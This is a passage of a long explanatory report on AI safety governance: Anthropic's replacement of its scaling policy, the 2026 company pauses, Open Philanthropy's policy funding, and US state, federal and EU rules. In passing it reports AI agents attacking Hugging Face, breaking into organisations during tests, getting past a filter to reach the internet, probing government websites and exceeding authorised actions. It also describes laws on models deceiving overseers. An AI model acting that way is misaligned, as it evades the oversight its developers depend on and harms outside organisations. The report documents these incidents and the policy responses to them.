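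The results for information security were more mixed. Anthropic's security team asked for more staff immediately after the company adopted the policy, and got them. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems. If a thief can copy only one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes 23 days to steal, which gives the company time to notice. But employees disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from taking a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he believed that on this reading Anthropic probably met it without the new limits. He also worried that the focus on theft had led the company to neglect more routine security.

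He concluded that a commitment works best when it is difficult but achievable. Companies kept only the pledges they could afford, as with cage-free eggs.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Until then it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The new version has no such commitment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two researchers who analysed it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the main changes. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these were:

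| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses, unless a rival's conduct triggers the exception | No commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic must have it at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Described for two levels ahead | Described for one level ahead |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of progress into one |
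| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. It kept its ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors did. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at similar cost.

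Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that the company could not meet the toughest requirements alone. RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

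Karnofsky called the first problem a "grey zone". Suppose a company can honestly call a risk low only if it puts the chance of serious danger below 5 per cent, while a legislature will act only if the chance seems to be above 90 per cent. The company might have to stop on its own for as long as the estimated chance stays between those figures. By February 2026, Anthropic had been in this position over biological weapons for nine months. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, as Shulman described, developers would have almost tripled theirs in that time.

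He added a reason that reflects less well on the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have been extremely damaging to the company. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Such pressure is a serious problem for any standard under which a company runs the test and is harmed by a bad result. The new policy reduces the pressure by removing most of the consequences of a bad result, but this also defeats much of the standard's purpose. Another solution would have been to let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while keeping the thresholds.

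Some of Anthropic's reasons were foreseeable in 2023. Karnofsky admitted that he already thought it would be very difficult to protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the commitment anyway because he thought companies should agree that such security was desirable and "figure something out" if time ran short. The critic who doubted the classifiers had also told Anthropic employees that the company could not defend itself against state-backed hackers. According to the critic, they dismissed the warning.

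### Whether the company broke its word

Many people felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Another argued that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time, but not to remove the condition for pausing, and that some had relied on that condition when choosing jobs. A discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any confidence in the policy.

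Karnofsky replied that he had never intended companies to pause alone, and that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He said the original aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky's record mostly supports him on the narrow question of a pause by one company. In 2023 he had told Wiblin that a standard could let a company proceed if a rival was about to build something equally dangerous. *If-Then Commitments* suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals ignored the rules. But he had also described the commitments in ways most readers would take as a promise to stop. When he joined Carnegie, he wrote that companies should have protections ready in time or pause development and deployment until they did. A paper he published that December again defined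 if-then commitments as including a delay if necessary (Karnofsky 2024). *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another early advocate, lists a higher chance of a pause among the ways Anthropic's first policy reduced risk. Someone who read only the headline commitments could reasonably have missed the exceptions.

Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who was speaking for the company, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. But Karnofsky had helped design the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted, and by his own account he began spending a lot of time advising the company on it about a year after its adoption, while he was still at Carnegie. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic, and led the work on it. He had already said in the July 2025 interview that policies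 should drop the unilateral pause.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new version, but later viewed it more positively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the overall danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

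Williams and Freund also criticized Anthropic for still setting its own goals, grading its own progress and deciding what to redact, while having to submit a report to outside review only in narrow circumstances. They said it could have made cheap but firm promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and should have campaigned harder for regulation if the real obstacle was that competitors would not slow down. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

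Karnofsky did not think much would be lost if they did, because he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly on its own. He thought it was a mistake to describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, because several companies did not believe in the risks or did not mind them, and would race whatever anyone else did. A promise to stop if others do has no effect on such companies. If he is right, the adoption cascade could not have restrained the companies that most needed restraining, and only governments could.

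Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete on the quality of their published reports instead. Outsiders can compare two Risk Reports, but they can learn little from a policy's text about how carefully a company follows it. Promising to publish reports is also much easier for newcomers. But a company that publishes a poor report still complies, and Karnofsky accepted that the pressure to write a good one would depend on how worried people were about AI.

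The new policy has been easier to change. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February to July 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after the rewrite, companies were pausing parts of their work, mostly because of accidents. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards results) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, although it no longer had a pledge that required this.

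One pause does appear to have resulted from a published standard. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Reuters, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. This is roughly what its framework required, since "Critical" systems need safeguards even during development. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release.

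OpenAI's later decisions had other causes. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause of all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. That problem concerns how the model behaves, whereas the OpenAI framework in METR's 2025 comparison tracked only dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

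Several of these pauses were also short. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week pause leaves a developer with about 5 per cent less than it would otherwise have. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would need a far longer delay, of years, to protect its models from states. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, and the company said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition resembles the one in Karnofsky's example standard, except that OpenAI alone would decide when it had been met.

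## Whether governments took the standards over

Karnofsky had forecast that if a government decided to regulate AI, it would hire private testers and auditors and copy their methods. By December 2026, three American states, the European Union and the White House had adopted rules or agreements on testing AI systems. Some of the people who shaped them came from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy. The state laws require large developers to publish a document very similar to a responsible scaling policy. No American rule requires an official's approval before a company releases a system.

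### Early doubts

When Karnofsky made the forecast, he was nervous about most ways governments might get involved. He explained why in February 2023, in *How major governments can help with the most important century* on Cold Takes. He wrote that governments are "stickier" than companies because they find it much harder to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also thought they cared too much about beating other countries to powerful AI and too little about dangers all countries would share. He added that asking a government for help might draw its attention to AI, and that even a very influential person could not predict what it would then do.

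He therefore had few suggestions. He thought governments should avoid premature steps, such as paying for research that makes AI more capable, and should hire or train people who took the largest risks seriously. His main practical proposal was to gather better intelligence on AI projects in other countries, which could reveal a real danger or prevent a needless race. He also wanted the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, which together spent over $10 billion a year, to fund alignment research.

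Laws are hard to change, so they can bind companies more firmly than voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after less than two and a half years, which it could not have done if a statute had required the pause. A funder that expects to learn a lot in the next few years has a reason to put off legislation that would be hard to revise, but companies can rewrite their promises in the meantime.

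By April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was ready to name specific policies. Two years earlier he had recommended none because he was unsure whether they would help or harm. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) lists measures that he guessed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He stressed that the opinions were his own, that each idea needed more scrutiny, and that he knew of none detailed enough to put into practice at once. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but that ambitious rules were justified when half the experts answering a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentioned the list in its next update to subscribers.

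Six of the twelve ideas concern licences, testing, security, reporting or emergency controls. This is what had become of them by late 2026:

| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters of them | President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report large clusters but required no licence. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| License the development of frontier models | Two senators proposed a licensing scheme in 2023, but Congress did not enact it. A 2026 executive order explicitly does not authorise one |
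| Require strong security for frontier models | Illinois will make large developers publish how they protect model weights, from 2028, but sets no minimum level |
| Require testing, some of it by an independent auditor | Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Federal testing is voluntary |
| Require reports of AI incidents | California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this |
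| Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | A bipartisan bill in Congress raised the possibility in 2026 |

American governments have mostly adopted the ideas that require companies to publish or report something, and have avoided those that would let officials refuse permission. Muehlhauser's other ideas were export controls on the models themselves, security features in chips, public funding for safety research and defensive security research, an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, and clearer liability for harm.

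He deliberately left out measures whose only benefit would be to slow AI down, such as denying developers the "fair use" defence for training on copyrighted text. He thought being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it in 2023. That approach depends heavily on licences and off-switches, the ideas that made the least progress.

*Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the list. One critic said that the chip features looked like a proposal for complete surveillance of computers, and predicted that the list would push activity underground and hurt the reputation of effective altruism.

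### Grants for policy staff

Open Philanthropy had been paying since 2019 for the kind of expertise that Karnofsky wanted governments to acquire. Its largest grants in this field went to organisations that study technology policy, train people for it, and sometimes send them into government:

| Recipient | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | 2019–21 | Research on technology and security |
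| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $2.9 million | 2022 | Salaries for the first group of policy fellows |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | A training programme in technology policy and a research fund |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Work on emerging technology |
| RAND | $2.5 million | 2024 | The same training programme and research fund |
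| RAND | $6 million | After July 2024 | Its Technology and Security Policy Center |

These grants total about $134 million, and 72 per cent of that went to CSET before Karnofsky published any of his essays on standards. Much of the capacity to influence Washington therefore predates the plan. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Cihon had worked, received much less in the sample of grants compared earlier.

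Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend all five gifts to his organisation. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House, as a reason for the first gift. A gift of this kind leaves the funder little control over the details, but the funder still influences policy by choosing who makes the decisions.

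The Horizon Institute trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, its fellows went to Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay someone's salary while they work for the government.

### The charge of undue influence

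Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing scheme for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

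The critics in the article made two main complaints. One was that the network drew lawmakers' attention from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation, to speculative ones. The other was regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

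Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the organisation did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or send them to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

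Levine's argument has held up fairly well for the laws that passed. Illinois imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Licensing, the policy that most worried Raji, never became law. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic to his charity, which weakened the accusation that he stood to gain personally. The stake was by then reportedly worth about $500 million.

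Two months later, Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House substantial written drafts for the order President Biden signed in October 2023, especially for Section 4. That section made developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. The order came a few months after leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher from the article as saying that RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions instead of helping the administration with its own priorities.

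A RAND spokesman said the organisation had offered only initial recommendations for some provisions. He had earlier told Politico that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed his colleague Brendan Bordelon, who had reported the story. Bordelon understood that Open Philanthropy's money often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on, which made it hard to refuse. He thought this discouraged sceptics in Washington from publicly criticising the focus on extinction. He also said even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere.

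In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz demanded an explanation from Matheny. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to Congress. Much of the letter is a partisan accusation of censorship, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the testimony with the order. The order did not include licensing, which Alstott had proposed to congressional staff in April 2023.

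According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny, while an official, used the 1970 law to bring Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

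The articles document that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy supplied people and draft text to the government, but they contain no evidence that the funder told anyone what to write. Open Philanthropy backed people who already took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and they recommended policies that followed from their views. This is normal in Washington, but few other donors were spending on the subject. One critic in POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided".

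The order only partly fulfilled Karnofsky's forecast, because the government had hardly any working system to copy. In October 2023 the only one was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which was a few weeks old. The White House was taking advice from think tanks about practices that hardly anyone had tried.

### The safety institutes

The closest match to the forecast about hiring is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a group Open Philanthropy had funded. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of NIST, the standards agency, and was set up because of Biden's order. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented his appointment as part of a wider pattern of influence by effective altruists. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test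 their models before release.

Britain hired from similar places for the institute it set up around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI. Both institutes used benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had helped fund. So for about a year, governments did roughly what Karnofsky had expected.

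In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Karnofsky had worried about the opposite problem, that governments would be stuck with outdated rules, but by October 2023 he had also recognised that a new president could undo an executive order.

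In 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. The centre stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

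METR raised $71 million in commitments in 2026, roughly seven times the American centre's annual budget. By late 2026 the best-funded American evaluator was still a charity, and a talented tester had little reason to leave it for the centre, which had no permanent leader.

Private testers were also publishing more than the government. On 1 December Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. It pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control. But it also sells private tests to AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, so readers have to take its independence partly on trust. NIST has started its own work too. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the agency will grade models on data it keeps private, which prevents developers from training on the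 answers.

### Classified tests

In May 2026 the White House considered going much further. According to the advocacy group Encode, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said on television that developers might have to prove future systems safe "just like an FDA drug". Karnofsky had used the same comparison in 2023 to explain what AI lacked. But on 21 May Trump withdrew the draft order, whose text Axios (2026) published. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, wrote that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly talked him out of it, and called the version he later signed "gutted".

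Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop classified benchmarks for what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
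3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline to take part at any stage, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

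Like Karnofsky's standards, the order uses tests for a dangerous ability to decide which models get special handling. The tests are secret, so developers cannot train towards them. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, and the government has no fixed response if a model is too dangerous to release. No public record connects the tests to the work that Open Philanthropy funded, and their secrecy makes a connection hard to confirm or rule out.

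The voluntary framework, like the tests, is secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

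A critique in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA helps write the benchmarks and decides who has passed them. Nobody outside the agency can correct a mistake in either direction, and developers have less reason to volunteer for a test they cannot see. The critique proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, run the tests and that the NSA make the final decision. It estimated the first-year cost at $30–75 million. The lower figure is three times the budget of the Commerce Department's centre.

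### State laws

Binding American rules have come from the states. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* pointed out that Biden's order had used the same figure for some of its duties. Analysts expected about 30 such models by 2027.

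A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in a training run of about 116 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $56 million, far less than the $1 billion that Muehlhauser had suggested as a possible threshold for export controls on models. The states therefore cover many more systems than he had in mind. A count of operations is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is, and a developer can make a model more capable without adding to the count. In this respect the federal order is closer to Karnofsky's example standard, because it tests what a model can do.

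From 2028, large developers in Illinois must publish a safety framework. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, this must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it secures model weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and what would lead it to revise the framework. Most of these elements also appear in METR's comparison of company policies. The law also addresses misaligned AI, which was a theoretical argument in 2022. The framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. A developer must also report any incident in which a model, outside a controlled test, deceives it to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

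This is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view that governments would take over something that already existed. But the summaries of the law don't mention the most important part of his example standard, a duty to state when the company would stop developing or releasing a model. Most of the policies in METR's comparison included such conditions, so the legislators asked for less than several companies had already offered.

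Companies can revise their frameworks, as long as they publish material changes within 30 days. Illinois also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, starting in January 2027. The ban makes the threat of a fraud case, which Bollard had described, explicit for AI. Like that threat, it does little against a company that openly weakens its promises.

Illinois is the only state that requires yearly outside audits, which check whether a company complies with its own framework. The company must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

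The argument over this clause was close to the one Karnofsky had predicted. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The existence of private auditors thus helped a legislature keep an audit requirement in a bill. Donors had paid for some of the early work that showed testing was possible, but Didech named no organisation, so the connection to Open Philanthropy's money is plausible but unproven.

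OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and lawmakers changed the audit clause partly in response to Anthropic's concerns. Critics might call this regulatory capture, though the companies were helping to pass a rule that applied to them. The auditors' independence is a more practical worry. The law has standards meant to exclude auditors with financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as borrowers did with bond raters.

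The penalties are small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company in the top category, with annual revenue just above $500 million, $3 million is about two days' revenue.

California's SB 53 does not require audits, but two bills that the state legislature passed in 2026 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would register AI auditors and set rules on their independence, while SB 813 would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for both as they went to the governor. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside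 audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of its sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million.

Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, with common testing and independent assessment. He hoped states would converge on a baseline that Congress could then write into law, a process OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

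### The European Union and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the current rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test and secure it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, 200 times the maximum for one repeat violation in Illinois.

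The link to the funded work is documented in this case. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the code of practice for these models, and METR has a small contract with the Commission's AI Office. Neither fact shows that Open Philanthropy caused the law. European institutions proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before Karnofsky's essays, and already had their own long tradition of product safety rules.

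In a non-binding White House accord of 29 September 2026, the leading companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump later put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, but according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the administration has not specified how it will monitor the companies' voluntary promises.

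| Rule | Does it bind developers? | Who checks? | Link to work that Open Philanthropy funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | State officials, from the companies' reports | Plausible, since the frameworks resemble company policies |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A state office | Plausible, for the same reason |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Outside auditors the company hires, then the attorney general | Plausible |
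| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission's AI Office and any experts it appoints | Documented, through people and a contract |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The NSA, with secret tests | None documented |
| White House accord | No | Auditors the company hires | Plausible, through METR's work inside companies |

### Enforcement abroad

Karnofsky had forecast that the United States would enforce a standard abroad. In Muehlhauser's milder version, the United States moved first and then persuaded influential countries to join, as it had done with its October 2022 limits on chip exports. Muehlhauser thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective.

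By late 2026 the United States had no binding national standard that it could press anyone to adopt. Its chip controls restrained China, but their main purpose was to preserve an American lead. The Trump administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but they do not require anyone in China to test a system.

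The United States began talking to China instead. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help keep each side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The channel involves no inspections, agreed tests or penalties, so it is much weaker than the agency Karnofsky imagined. It is closer to the treaties in his December 2022 essay than to the American pressure described in the playbook. OpenAI has also called for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

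Access to markets has done more to spread rules across borders than talks or force. According to Mondaq, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the company is based. The EU also applies its rules to foreign companies that sell there. Cihon described this mechanism in 2019. It does not affect a government's own project, or a Chinese model that nobody in those markets can use.
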